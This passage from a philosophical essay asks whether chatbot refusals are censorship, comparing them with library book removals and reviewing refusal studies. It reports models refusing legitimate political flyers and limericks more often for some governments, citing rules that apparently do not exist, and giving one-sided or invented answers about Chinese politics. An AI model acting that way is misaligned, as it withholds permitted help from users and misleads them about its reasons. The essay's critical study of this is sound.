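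Brown also draws on Rubén Marciel, who argues that citizens need to be well informed themselves and need their fellow citizens to be well informed too, because ignorant voters support harmful policies. This second need means that even people who never use a chatbot have grounds to complain when one declines to answer, much as Mill thought that silencing an opinion harmed the whole public.

Listeners' interests are enough to answer the objection that nobody is silenced, but they don't show that a given refusal is wrong. In a shorter essay, *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (2026), Brown points out that a right to information may require governments either to leave chatbots alone or to make them present several views of a controversy. Listeners also have an interest in not being misled, which some refusals protect.

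### Silence and suppression

One could also argue that a refusal is an omission, and that not speaking is different from suppressing speech. A stranger on the street who won't answer a question isn't censoring anyone. Users had no answer from the chatbot before it existed, so a refusal seems to leave them no worse off.

In the first chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill writes that a person may harm others "not only by his actions but by his inaction", and is accountable to them either way. His examples include failing to save a life and refusing to give evidence in court. But he adds that society needs much more caution before it compels anyone to act. He thinks people should generally be held responsible for harm they do, but only exceptionally for harm they fail to prevent.

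This passage gives critics of refusals only limited support. Mill is discussing when people are answerable for harm, and he doesn't suggest that staying silent is a way of censoring. His examples are also cases where there is plainly a duty to act, and it is much less obvious that a company has a duty to answer a stranger's questions about history or politics. At most, his remark means that a company can't fully defend a refusal by saying it only stayed silent.

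A better reply is that most refusals involve more than omission, because a developer builds a model that can answer a question and then stops it from doing so, sometimes by discarding an answer the model has already written.

A developer that offers answers on almost any subject, and then removes one point of view, is deciding what other people may hear from a source it has encouraged them to use. The developer might reply that it is discarding its own words, as a novelist might tear up a page while deciding what to say. But developers don't usually present a chatbot's answers as their own opinions, and as Brown notes, chatbots constantly produce statements that their developers would probably disagree with.

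*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes refusals as embedding moral judgments that a system has learned or its developers have programmed into it. A user told that a question is inappropriate learns what the developer, or the model's training, treats as inappropriate. Such a refusal communicates a judgment as well as withholding an answer, though a developer could avoid this with neutral wording.

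The omission defence is strongest when a model openly declines to answer, names the subject and suggests where else to look. It is weakest when the model silently omits something, because an answer that appears complete leaves the user uninformed and also gives them a reason to stop looking.

### A refusal to help

A user who wants a protest flyer is a speaker as well as a listener. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, best known for reviewing Meta's decisions about what people may post, asked ten models to write flyers criticising leaders and governments around the world. Claude Opus 4 declined to write one against the Chinese government. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the King of Thailand and cited Thai laws against insulting the monarchy. The requests came from Australia, where those laws don't apply. AEI's *Chilling Political Dissent* gives the example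 of people in Brisbane who want to demonstrate about events in China or Saudi Arabia. Their protest would be legal, but a chatbot might be less willing to help them prepare for it.

A defender of refusals can argue that the demonstrators are still free to speak. Freedom of speech is traditionally a right against interference, and it does not entitle anyone to help with writing. The demonstrators can write their own flyer, as people did before AI models could do it for them.

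This objection defeats the claim that every unhelpful answer restricts speech, but it works less well when a model helps some speakers and not others. Brown makes a similar distinction about social media. If a platform deliberately hides a post, it interferes with the writer, even though the post remains online. If few people see a post because the platform's algorithm predicts that it will bore them, it is harder to say that the platform has wronged the writer. Similarly, a model that writes dull flyers for everyone has not interfered with anybody. But the Oversight Board found models that cited a general policy against criticising named leaders when the target was Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, yet wrote the flyer when the target was Donald Trump or King Charles III.

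According to Brown, the philosopher Sarah Fisher argues that text from a chatbot is not simply the user's own speech, because the model chooses so much of the detailed wording, and that it therefore has less expressive value than something a person wrote. If so, withholding the flyer would not withhold the demonstrators' speech. However, Fisher does not extend this conclusion to users who adopt the text. People who check a flyer, agree with it and hand it out under their own names are clearly expressing something, even if the model chose the wording.

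Users can have an interest in expression even if they never publish anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that people work out what they think partly by putting it into words and discussing it with others. Someone who asks a chatbot for help wording a half-formed objection to a war may be doing this. If the chatbot declines, the effect on expression is still usually small, since the user can write the objection down or talk to a friend. The effect is larger for someone who writes with difficulty or has to work in a second language.

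### Is it self-censorship?

One could also describe a refusal as self-censorship by the chatbot or the company behind it. Elford (2026), in *What's Wrong With Self-Censorship?*, counts silence as self-censorship only if it is voluntary. On this view, a woman who hides her faith to avoid being burned at the stake is a victim of other people's censorship, while someone who keeps quiet to avoid a mild rebuke from friends has censored himself. Elford also cites John Horton, who says that in the relevant cases the self is both the author and the instrument of censorship.

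In a chatbot, the developer sets the rule and the model applies it, so the two roles belong to different parties. Elford's examples of teachers show why this matters. Jeannette is a creationist who teaches evolution because she accepts that the school may set the curriculum. Clarke teaches a view of sexual morality that he rejects, but only because he fears losing his job. Elford finds Clarke's silence troubling and Jeannette's harmless, because Clarke is giving in to a judgment he doesn't share.

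Comparing a model with either teacher assumes that the model has its own view of what it should say. Brown doubts that AI systems can reflectively endorse or reject anything. If they can, the same training that taught a model the rule probably also shaped its opinion of the rule. The model would then be more like Hercule, another of Elford's characters, who keeps quiet about atheism because other people have conditioned him to think it evil. Elford thinks Hercule's conditioning is regrettable, but for different reasons than ordinary self-censorship is. Either way, calling a refusal the model's self-censorship obscures who made the decision.

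The description fits the company better. Elford explains that Messina distinguishes self-censorship, which comes from fear of personal consequences, from self-restraint, which comes from a sincere judgment that something is not fit to say. A company censors itself if it blocks an answer it sees nothing wrong with to avoid bad headlines, but it exercises self-restraint if it blocks instructions for making a poison because it thinks nobody should publish them. If a government threatens to ruin a company for answering, the company's silence may not be voluntary, in which case the government is the censor.

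Even so, "self-censorship" describes only part of what the company does. A columnist who cuts a paragraph withholds her own opinion, but a developer that stops its model from writing a flyer withholds words the user wanted to adopt, and one that stops it from writing a summary withholds what a third person wrote. Other people therefore bear much of the loss, even if the company is censoring itself.

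*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* notes that exposure to systematic censorship can lead users to censor themselves too. A user who has been lectured several times about appropriateness might stop asking about a subject without ever agreeing that it is off limits, which is close to the self-censorship that worries Elford.

### Four conditions

These arguments suggest a test for whether a refusal is censorship:

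1. **Ability.** The model could have answered.
2. **Reason.** The refusal is due to what people might think after reading the answer, or to an interest of the developer's that depends on the opinion expressed. It is not due to inability or a concrete harm.
3. **Barrier.** The refusal makes it significantly harder for this user to get the answer or express the view.
4. **Secrecy.** The user cannot see or contest the reason.

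The conditions on ability, reason and barrier are all necessary. Secrecy makes censorship worse, but a refusal can be censorship without it.

If the model could not have answered, nobody has withheld anything. The best evidence that it could have is how the same model handles a similar request. A model that writes a flyer against one king can write one against another. A rival model's success is weaker evidence because the rival may have different knowledge, but it can show that the task is feasible. In the Oversight Board's tests, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for critical flyers and poems. This test of ability does not cover a developer that filters a subject out of the training text, although the same objections can apply to the filter.

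The condition on reason separates censorship from other ways of withholding something. A harm is concrete if an answer can cause it without persuading anyone of an opinion. A working recipe for nerve gas is dangerous whatever its reader believes, whereas an essay in favour of violent revolution can do harm only if it convinces someone. The legal scholar David Strauss draws a similar line for governments, arguing that they may not suppress speech on the grounds that it is likely to persuade people to do something harmful. Defamation is a difficult case for this test because a false accusation hurts its victim through what other people come to believe. The test should count injury to a particular person's reputation as a concrete harm, since preventing it is meant to protect that person rather than to settle a public question.

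Cohen and Cohen would probably object that this condition brings moral considerations into a definition that should be neutral. To some extent it does, but the alternative is to call every refusal censorship, including the refusal to explain how to make nerve gas, and then find another word for the refusals that critics have in mind. A refusal that meets the test is not always wrong, but the developer needs a justification strong enough to answer Mill's argument.

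Traldi's example of a gardening magazine shows how to treat the developer's interests. A gardening company's chatbot that declines all political questions is keeping to its subject. A general assistant meets the condition if it will argue for one side of a dispute but not the other because customers would complain. In FIRE's *'Private Censorship' with J.P. Messina*, Messina makes a similar point about employers. He thinks a company with a real business purpose may keep politics out of the workplace, but he is more doubtful about punishing employees for what they say elsewhere.

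The reason for a refusal is often hard to establish. El Touny argues that refusals are an exercise of power, shaped by institutions' efforts to manage risk, rather than neutral safeguards. That may be true of many refusals, but each case needs evidence beyond the chatbot's own explanation. The Oversight Board found that models cited rules that apparently did not exist, and it could not determine what caused the differences between countries. Those differences might come from deliberate restrictions, from training that rewards caution, or from patterns in the training text. The Board says the result could amount to "censorship-by-proxy" whether or not anyone intended it.

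Cohen and Cohen, by contrast, hold that nobody can censor by accident. Their view is more plausible, since a developer that doesn't know about a pattern of refusals has no reason for it. But once somebody shows the developer the pattern, the developer has to decide whether to leave it in place, and the reason for that decision can meet the condition. An accidental refusal may still do the damage Mill described, because the user loses the same answer as if the refusal were deliberate.

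Whether censorship requires a barrier is more controversial. Messina counts attempted suppression as censorship, while Cohen and Cohen think an attempt has to succeed at least partly. They say that Twitter censored Donald Trump when it banned him, even though he could speak elsewhere, because he lost access to a particular audience. If Copilot declines to write a summary and the user gets the same summary from ChatGPT a minute later, the user has lost almost nothing. The refusal therefore seems not to have censored that user, whatever the developer was trying to do.

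The same refusal can be a barrier for another user. An employer may allow only one chatbot, every major model may decline the same question, or the user may not know that other products would answer. In the interview with FIRE, Messina argues that it would be more worrying for a telephone company to cut off a neo-Nazi than for a social media platform to ban one, since people need the telephone for everything, including getting a grandmother to hospital. Customers can also choose between platforms with different rules. Chatbots are currently more like platforms in this respect, but become more like the telephone as people use them for more things and their rules become more alike. Cohen and Cohen add that the extent of censorship depends on how many people it affects, how effectively, in how many settings and for how long. A small barrier for a hundred million users could therefore matter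 more than a high one for a few.

A refusal doesn't have to be secret to be censorship, because a lot of censorship is open. The Comstock Act of 1873, which made it a crime to send "lascivious" material through the American mail, was a published law, and the Catholic Church printed its list of forbidden books for centuries. Explaining a refusal doesn't stop it from being censorship either, if the reason is that users might come to the wrong conclusion.

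Secrecy still makes declining to answer much worse. Friedland lists the questions Messina would ask about private censors, including whether the censor acts openly and whether it has a near-monopoly. These two questions are connected for a chatbot's users, because people who know what a model has declined to tell them, and why, can dispute the reason or ask elsewhere. If the model leaves something out without telling them, they have no reason to do either, so even an easily available competitor may not help them.

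## How does a refusal differ from removing a book from a library?

Every library leaves out most of the books ever published, and few people call that censorship. Many do call it censorship when officials remove a novel because they dislike its ideas. Defenders of AI refusals will compare them to leaving a book out of the collection, while critics will compare them to removing one for its ideas. Librarians have been trying to distinguish the two for decades, and much of what they say applies to chatbots.

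### Selection and censorship

In his 1953 article *Not Censorship But Selection*, the American librarian Lester Asheim imagined a reader who can't get James Joyce's *Ulysses*. Customs officers may have stopped it at the border, a local pressure group may have forced it off the shelves, or the librarian may have decided not to buy it. The reader goes without the book in all three cases, so Asheim asked whether librarians could honestly call their own decision selection and the other two censorship.

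A legal ban stops everyone from circulating a book, whereas a librarian says only, "I will not circulate it", and leaves the reader free to look elsewhere. Asheim didn't think this was enough to excuse librarians. In many small towns the library was the only practical source of books, so its decision effectively banned a book for the whole community. But if reach determined what counts as censorship, a small-town library that skipped an expensive scholarly work would be censoring, and a city library that rejected a book of minority political opinion would not.

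Librarians also point out that no library can house or afford everything, so it has to reject some books. Asheim accepted this but thought it dishonest to stop there, because librarians would reject some books even if money were no problem. They judge the author's sincerity, the quality of the writing, the likely effect on readers and the customs of the community. Censors use the same standards, and readers easily apply them more leniently to views they share. In the survey behind *The polarization of literary censorship in the U.S.*, liberals and conservatives were both willing to let children read books that reflected their own values, but not books that might expose the children to the other side's.

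Asheim concluded that selection differs from censorship in how people apply the standards. A selector looks for reasons to keep a book, so they judge the whole work. They consider what is in the book and ask how a rational, intelligent adult would react to it. A censor looks for reasons to reject the book, so they search for offensive passages until "four letters have outweighed five hundred pages". They worry about how the weak and the irrational would react, and may reject a book because of its author's politics or private life. Asheim also counted it as censorship when librarians avoid a book because they expect complaints and fear for their jobs.

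### Would a refusal count as selection?

A refusal has limited reach, because a developer that stops its model from answering does not stop a newspaper, a library or a rival company from doing so. Asheim's small-town objection still applies to people who get most of their information from one chatbot, and it will apply more widely if many people come to rely on a few models.

Shortage is a much weaker excuse for a chatbot than for a library, because a model doesn't have to drop one answer to make room for another. The nearest equivalent is the time and money it takes to build a classifier that can distinguish a biology student from someone planning an attack. A developer may use a cruder classifier in the meantime, which may explain the broad biology block that Anthropic first placed on Fable 5. But this excuse no longer holds once the developer can afford a better one.

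Classifiers do badly on Asheim's main test because they are built only to find reasons to reject. They can also judge a part instead of the whole, as may have happened when Copilot blocked the Lavender article. OpenAI's extra checks on accounts that have sent risky questions resemble the censor's interest in the author's life, except that they concern the reader. Safe completions are closer to selection because the training rewards a model for saying as much as it safely can.

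The same question came up earlier with library internet filters. In the 2002 article *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace*, June Pinnell-Stevens rejected the claim that using a filter is the same as a librarian declining to buy something. Filter companies kept their lists of blocked sites secret, so librarians could not review what they were excluding, and the companies admitted that the filters also blocked lawful material. Pinnell-Stevens called this censorship, especially where a library offered no unfiltered access. An AI developer that builds its own classifier has more control than those librarians had, but it doesn't review each blocked answer either.

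Asheim's test suits opinions better than techniques. He wrote that no solid studies showed that books harm their readers, and he was thinking of works like *Ulysses*. Fear of an irrational reader is a poor reason to keep a novel from everyone else, but it is a better reason to withhold a method for making a pathogen more infectious. A developer that looks for danger first in such a case isn't showing the distrust of readers that Asheim objected to.

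### Little v. Llano County

American courts have found the distinction between selection and censorship hard to apply. In Llano County, Texas, officials had 17 books removed from the county library after residents complained. Seven were children's books with titles like *Larry the Farting Leprechaun*. The others included a sex-education book with cartoon drawings, a memoir by a transgender teenager, Isabel Wilkerson's *Caste* and a history of the Ku Klux Klan.

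Seven library users sued Llano County officials in 2022 for removing 17 books. The officials said they had been "weeding", the routine removal of books that are inaccurate, worn out or seldom borrowed. A federal judge found that they had probably acted to keep readers from particular views, and ordered them to return all 17. A panel of three appeal judges reduced the number to eight. The full Fifth Circuit then reheard the case and, in *Little v. Llano County* (2025), dismissed the free speech claims by 10 votes to 7.

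The main precedent gave them little guidance. In *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), students challenged a school board that had removed books from a school library. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iowa Law Barring Books* (2026), four Supreme Court justices thought officials may not remove books because of their viewpoint, four thought they may, and Justice Byron White declined to decide. All nine accepted that a school could remove "pervasively vulgar" books. Only three justices relied on a right to receive information. The Fifth Circuit held that *Pico* set no precedent on free speech.

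The ten judges in the majority gave several reasons why library users could not rely on that right. It protects people from interference when they receive someone else's speech, but it does not oblige the government to supply that speech. If users could challenge a removal, they could also challenge a library's failure to buy a book, since either leaves them without it. Judges would also have no workable standard for reviewing removals, because a librarian who discards a Klansman's book as inaccurate is also rejecting its viewpoint. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan wrote in the introduction that "No one is banning (or burning) books", since readers can still buy a removed book or borrow it elsewhere.

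Seven of the ten went further and held that a library's choice of books is the government's own speech, much like a museum's choice of paintings. They thought that a library, by choosing a book, tells the public the book is worth reading. They relied partly on a 2003 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring libraries that took certain federal money to install internet filters. Pinnell-Stevens may still have been right to call the filters censorship, since censorship can be lawful.

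Judge Stephen Higginson dissented. In passages reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit*, he described the removals as politically motivated and meant to deny the public access to disfavoured ideas. He would have sent the case to trial to settle the facts. He also argued that the case against such removals is stronger for a public library than for a school, because a government has no role in instilling values in the adults it answers to.

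Another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, had disagreed about government speech in 2024, when it rejected Iowa's claim that the contents of school libraries are the state's own speech, according to Publishers Weekly's *Appeals Court Delivers a Mixed Decision in Iowa Book Banning Case* (2024). But in April 2026 an Eighth Circuit panel followed the Llano ruling on the right to receive information, as The Volokh Conspiracy reported. The panel treated school libraries as part of the curriculum and let Iowa bar books describing sex acts from them. The two courts are now closer, though the Eighth Circuit's rulings cover only schools.

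The Supreme Court declined to hear the Llano case (No. 25-284) on December 8, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Little v. Llano County*, and The Texas Tribune reported that it gave no reason. Declining a case does not decide who was right. The appeals court's decision binds courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and a similar dispute over Florida's school libraries was still before a third appeals court in August 2026, according to Jensen's *The Court Case in Oregon That Could Have Book Censorship Repercussions* (2026).

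The First Amendment restrains governments, so none of this settles what a company may do with its chatbot. The majority's reasoning is still useful, because if a right to receive speech doesn't oblige a county to supply books, it is hard to see how it could oblige a company to supply answers. The museum argument applies less well to chatbots, because someone who asks for a summary of an article wants to know what is in it and is unlikely to take the summary as the developer's recommendation.

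Duncan also argues that libraries must exclude some ideas, and invites anyone who doubts this to ask a librarian for the Holocaust denial section. This is a good argument about library collections, but a library that holds no denial literature can still hold histories of it. A chatbot can similarly explain in one reply what deniers claim and how historians know it is false. The need to exclude falsehoods therefore gives a chatbot little reason to refuse a question about Holocaust denial.

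### The two acts compared

| Point of comparison | Removing a library book | Refusing a request |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a finished work with an author? | Yes | Usually not, unless the user asked about an existing text |
| Who can see the gap? | Anyone who looks for the title | The user, if the refusal is open; nobody else |
| Is there a recorded reason and an appeal? | Often, through complaints, minutes, hearings or a lawsuit | Seldom more than the reply itself and the developer's general rules |
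| What does the rule apply to? | A title | Each request, in its context |
| Does rewording help? | No | Often |
| How far does one decision reach? | One library or school district, unless others copy it | Every user of the product, and perhaps other products built on the model |
| Can people get it elsewhere? | Usually, at some cost in time or money | Often within seconds, if another source will provide it |

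On several of these points a refusal does less harm. Removing a book deprives its author of readers, whereas no existing work disappears when a chatbot declines to write an essay. Even when Copilot declined to summarise the Lavender article, the article stayed online. On the other hand, a reader who notices that a library book is gone knows that it exists and can find the same text in a shop. When a chatbot declines to respond to one person's half-formed objection, the answer it would have written isn't available in any shop.

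A refusal can also be narrower, because a model can leave out one dangerous detail and supply the rest, while a library that objects to one page usually has to keep or remove the whole book. Rewording the request also gives the user another chance, as it did with OpenAI's o3. But this favours people who know how to phrase a request, who aren't necessarily those with the best reasons for asking.

The majority's point about availability is stronger for many refusals than it was for Llano County's books. A resident who can't afford a book may have to wait for another library to lend it, while a second chatbot may answer immediately and for free. That advantage disappears for users who face a real barrier, as defined in the four-condition test for censorship.

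Refusals compare badly with book removals because they leave much less of a record of the reasons. A chatbot's user gets a sentence or two, which may not give the real reason. In Llano County, by contrast, the library users' lawyers could question officials about the complaints and the supposed weeding, and a judge heard seven witnesses over two days. In October 2026 another federal appeals court ruled that lawyers may question school board members under oath about removing books, according to Waagmeester's *School board members can be deposed for removing library books* (2026). The State Library of Oregon also publishes an annual list of attempts to restrict library materials, most recently in its *Oregon Intellectual Freedom Clearinghouse 2026 Report* (2026).

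Libraries don't always meet this standard. A study of Los Angeles area high schools, *Adoption and Implementation of California State Transgender and Nonbinary Protections*, describes one librarian who had drafted a procedure for handling requests to remove books. No other school in the sample had done anything similar, and the district had not yet considered the draft. Officials can also give false reasons, but when they give them in public, opponents can test them, as the users in Llano County did.

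A library can also hide the fact that books are missing from its shelves, as happened in Llano County. After the lawsuit began, the library kept the 17 books behind the counter and out of the catalogue, so readers could borrow them only if they knew to ask. A chatbot does much the same when it leaves out a criticism that it would supply if asked directly. The library's omission was easier to discover because readers already had a list of titles.

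The other serious disadvantage is reach. A decision in Llano County affected one small library system, and campaigners who wanted the same books removed elsewhere had to persuade other officials one at a time. A developer can change what its chatbot will discuss for every user at once, in countries where the subject means quite different things. A mistake in a classifier spreads just as fast, though the developer can also correct it as quickly.

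### What book bans do to readership

Trying to suppress something sometimes draws attention to it. This is often called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to limit access to a photograph of her house led many more people to look at it. According to an 1877 note, *Inhibition of Publication and Its Results*, one English book had sold 500 copies before its publishers faced prosecution and 125,000 since. More recently, US print sales of Maia Kobabe's *Gender Queer* rose 130% in one month after dozens of schools had removed it, as The Hill reported. People remember these cases because they are striking, so they may not be typical.

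The best evidence comes from *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025), which used monthly library loan data from 38 US states from January 2021 to June 2022. It compared the 25 titles that schools and libraries had banned most often with 349 other titles that had similar earlier circulation but different themes. Average circulation of the 25 banned titles rose 14.9% after the bans, compared with 0.8% for the other titles.

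Part of that gap could come from the season or from differences between states. The researchers therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in the comparison books from the change in the banned ones. Because different titles had their first bans in different months, a single national event is less likely to explain the result. The model estimated the change in the logarithm of circulation as 0.113, which corresponds to

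e^0.113 − 1 ≈ 0.12,

or an increase of about 12% over the six months after a title's first ban. In states with no bans at all, the increase was 11.2%.

This rise did not extend to most banned books. Of the 468 titles in the data, the 443 outside the top 25 showed no detectable change. Within the top 25, the study estimated that books with high visibility on Twitter gained roughly 25%, while the rest had no significant gain. Lesser-known authors accounted for the whole increase. Records from the Seattle Public Library suggested that children were among the new readers.

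By contrast, *Book bans in political context* (Goncalves and colleagues, 2024) found that books banned in American schools were seldom popular beforehand and that bans did not tend to increase sales. The researchers counted 2,532 bans in the 2021–22 school year, according to infoDOCKET's *Book Bans in Political Context* (2024). Spoon, one of the researchers, told the University of Colorado Boulder, "I don't think many people even know about these books being banned." The two studies agree if a few famous titles are considered separately, since most bans attract little attention and leave national readership about the same.

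Neither result shows that bans are harmless. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues had figures for whole states, so they could not see what happened at the libraries that removed the books. A child there may have lost the only available copy while adults elsewhere borrowed more. The study also provides little evidence about books that schools never buy or authors never write. PEN America, which campaigns against book bans, reports that sales at Levine Querido, a small publisher of under-represented writers, were down 50% by 2023. There is no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of that fall came from the bans.

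### A refusal leaves no title to look for

One result in the circulation study is particularly relevant to chatbots. The bans did not increase the circulation of similar books, or of other books by the same authors. People heard that officials had removed a particular book, became curious about it, and borrowed it.

Most refusals give people nothing as definite as a book to look for. When a chatbot declines to write a poem about a king, the user has no title to order or recommend to friends, and no author or publisher has an interest in publicising the refusal. The refusal happens in a private conversation, and someone who tries to confirm it may word the request differently and get an answer. The 443 less prominent banned books had titles and still gained no readers, so ordinary refusals probably attract even less curiosity. This is an inference from research on books, and chatbot users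 may behave differently.

Some refusals resemble a famous ban. The Lavender article had a title and a known subject, and El Touny's published account of Copilot's refusal drew attention to the article. An open refusal on a named subject can become news if enough people report it, which is much less likely with a silent omission.

A developer could restore some of this publicity by publishing a list of the subjects its model declines, as Oregon does for challenged books. Readers could then see which political opinions they were missing. But a list of dangerous techniques might also help an attacker work out what to look for, so for those subjects it is an advantage that a refusal has no title.

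## Which political and moral questions do deployed models decline?

Without a published list of the subjects a model declines, outsiders have to send it many requests and count the refusals. Researchers have done this with protest flyers, questions about Chinese politics, Wikipedia articles and requests for help breaking unjust rules. They found that most models will discuss most political subjects, but that refusals are much more common when a request concerns certain governments, argues for one side, or asks for practical help defying authority.

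In 2024 Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, gave leading chatbots 140 prompts on controversial subjects, such as European colonialism's role in the climate crisis. None of the prompts asked for hate speech, but the chatbots refused 40% of them. Every chatbot refused to write a post opposing transgender women's participation in women's tournaments, but most wrote one supporting it. This uneven treatment is more revealing than the overall refusal rate, because the chatbots that wrote the supporting post were also capable of writing the opposing one.

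Companies have changed their policies since then. OpenAI, for example, announced in February 2025 that it would prioritize "intellectual freedom". But later researchers asked chatbots different questions, so comparing the refusal rates they found with the 40% would not show how much chatbots have changed.

### Criticism of governments

In March 2026 the Oversight Board sent ten models from six companies seven requests about each of ten jurisdictions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or hardly enforce them. Each request had four versions, aimed at a high office, a named person, a governing institution and the government in general. The Board sent every version five times, for a possible

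10 models × 7 requests × 10 jurisdictions × 4 targets × 5 repeats = 14,000

responses. Technical failures reduced this to 13,524.

Two of the seven requests asked for criticism, as a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. Models refused 14% of these requests about permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

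The Board counted a flyer as a refusal if it praised its target or stayed neutral. This seems fair, since the person asked for criticism and didn't get it. Automated classifiers sorted the responses and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample.

Some models treated the two groups of jurisdictions alike, while others treated them very differently. The table gives the refusal rates for eight of the ten.

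| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Google makes both Gemini models, so if it had a policy of protecting foreign rulers from criticism, Gemini 3 Flash would probably have refused some of these requests too.

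A country's laws don't fully predict the refusals either. Turkey enforces its laws against insulting the president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five flyers against President Erdogan, while refusing all five against the king of Cambodia. Taiwan protects political speech well, yet requests to criticize Taiwanese targets had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above one of the restrictive jurisdictions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of these requests, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions. This may be because models learn to treat anything connected with China's disputes as sensitive, whatever the local law.

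The Board sent its requests from Australia, so it is concerned that these refusals extend repressive laws to users in free countries. But the flyer request began "There is a protest in" followed by the name of the jurisdiction, and it didn't mention Australia. When the jurisdiction was Saudi Arabia, the request could reasonably be read as coming from someone there, where handing out the flyer might lead to arrest. Some refusals mentioned danger to the people involved. Under Mill's harm principle, this danger supports adding a warning to the flyer rather than withholding it, though it still makes the refusals look less like deference to the Saudi government. The limerick request avoids this problem because it didn't mention a protest, but the Board's main figures combine the two requests, and nearly every model refused flyers more often than limericks.

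The study has other limits. The Board wrote only in English and used the models directly, with the cloud providers' extra safety filters switched off. Chatbot apps add the company's own instructions and classifiers, which could cause more refusals. The Board also told every model to follow the user's instructions exactly, which may have reduced refusals. Developers have released newer models since March, including Anthropic's Fable 5, and the results may not apply to them.

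### Opinions, protest and violence

In three other requests, the user asked for a yes or no about a leader or institution: whether they had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against them, and whether the user should support them. Models declined these requests 41% of the time for both groups of jurisdictions, with no significant difference between the two.

Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and the two DeepSeek models almost always answered, while Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash usually declined. The Board counted an answer as a refusal if it gave reasons on both sides without choosing one. Giving both sides is hardly censorship, and Mill would probably have thought it more useful than a one-word answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote every critical flyer and limerick but seldom gave its own opinion. This combination is reasonable for a chatbot, because users can express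 their views without the chatbot pressing its own on them.

When models did answer, they were more likely to say that users should support permissive governments and that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick and the DeepSeek models accounted for most of the difference on protest. The Board found that 133 of 232 responses (57%) advising against protest in restrictive jurisdictions mentioned risk, compared with 18 of 145 (12%) in permissive ones.

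The Board had asked whether there were good reasons to protest. Concern for a protester's safety is understandable, since danger is a reason to stay at home, but danger does not make a grievance less justified. Most answers were a single word, so a user who saw only "No" could easily conclude that the government had done nothing to deserve a protest.

A count of refusals can miss models that answer but give almost entirely one side, as DeepSeek's models did about China. DeepSeek-V3 gave 60 usable answers to the opinion questions about Chinese leaders and institutions, and all 60 were favourable. Of DeepSeek-R1's 56 answers, 84% were favourable, compared with only 2% of its answers about Turkey.

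Of the last two requests, one asked for a limerick depicting or endorsing violence against the target, and the other for a reasoned argument that such violence was justified. Models refused more than 90% of these for both groups of jurisdictions. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception. It supplied the argument 46% of the time, sometimes citing a right to revolution or the old doctrine of tyrannicide. Mill thought anyone should be free to defend that doctrine. But many of the Board's requests named living leaders, which brings them closer to urging a particular killing. A model could decline such a request and still explain the general arguments for and against killing tyrants.

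### Models and their home countries

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tested whether models from China withhold more about Chinese politics than models from elsewhere. They wrote 145 questions, drawing on Human Rights Watch reports, events the Chinese government had censored on social media, and Wikipedia pages it had blocked. They put these questions to four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025, generally in 100 separate conversations per model.

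When Pan and Xu asked their questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3%. Pan and Xu identified refusals by key phrases, including the Chinese for "I don't know", so they counted some admissions of ignorance as refusals, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, and some were completely wrong. One model said that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, was a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Another described internet censorship as lawful management that created a "clean space", without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. These errors could come from deliberate filtering or from a lack of knowledge. A user who didn't already know about Liu would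 be worse off with the invented biography than with a refusal.

Pan and Xu suspect that government regulation explains the difference in refusals between Chinese and American models. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required AI companies to uphold "core socialist values", and many must pass a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu first tested another explanation, that the models had simply absorbed the gaps in Chinese-language text. If so, the models should have refused far more in Chinese than in English. All of them refused more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models.

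They then looked at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people in China can discuss publicly, and the gap narrowed considerably. If Chinese models were refusing because they were less capable, or because their customers wanted something different, they should have refused these questions as well.

These comparisons make technical weakness an unlikely explanation, but they are less able to distinguish direct compliance with the rules from the effects of censored training text. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have removed much information about protests from the Chinese internet. A model trained on what remains would have the least information about the subjects the government considers sensitive. Government censorship would be responsible in either case, but if the training text is the cause, the company may not have added any censorship of its own. ChatGLM, whose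 version predates the rules, refused much less than the other Chinese models. This fits the regulatory explanation, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain it, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved a cause.

Some models from Russia and the United States, as well as China, refuse more often when asked about political figures from their own countries. Noels and colleagues examined 156,486 descriptions of political figures and found that 3.3% were refusals. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often about Chinese figures than others. Gemini, with its default safety settings, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. An American company might well limit what its chatbot says about American politicians to avoid accusations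 of bias, even if no law requires it to.

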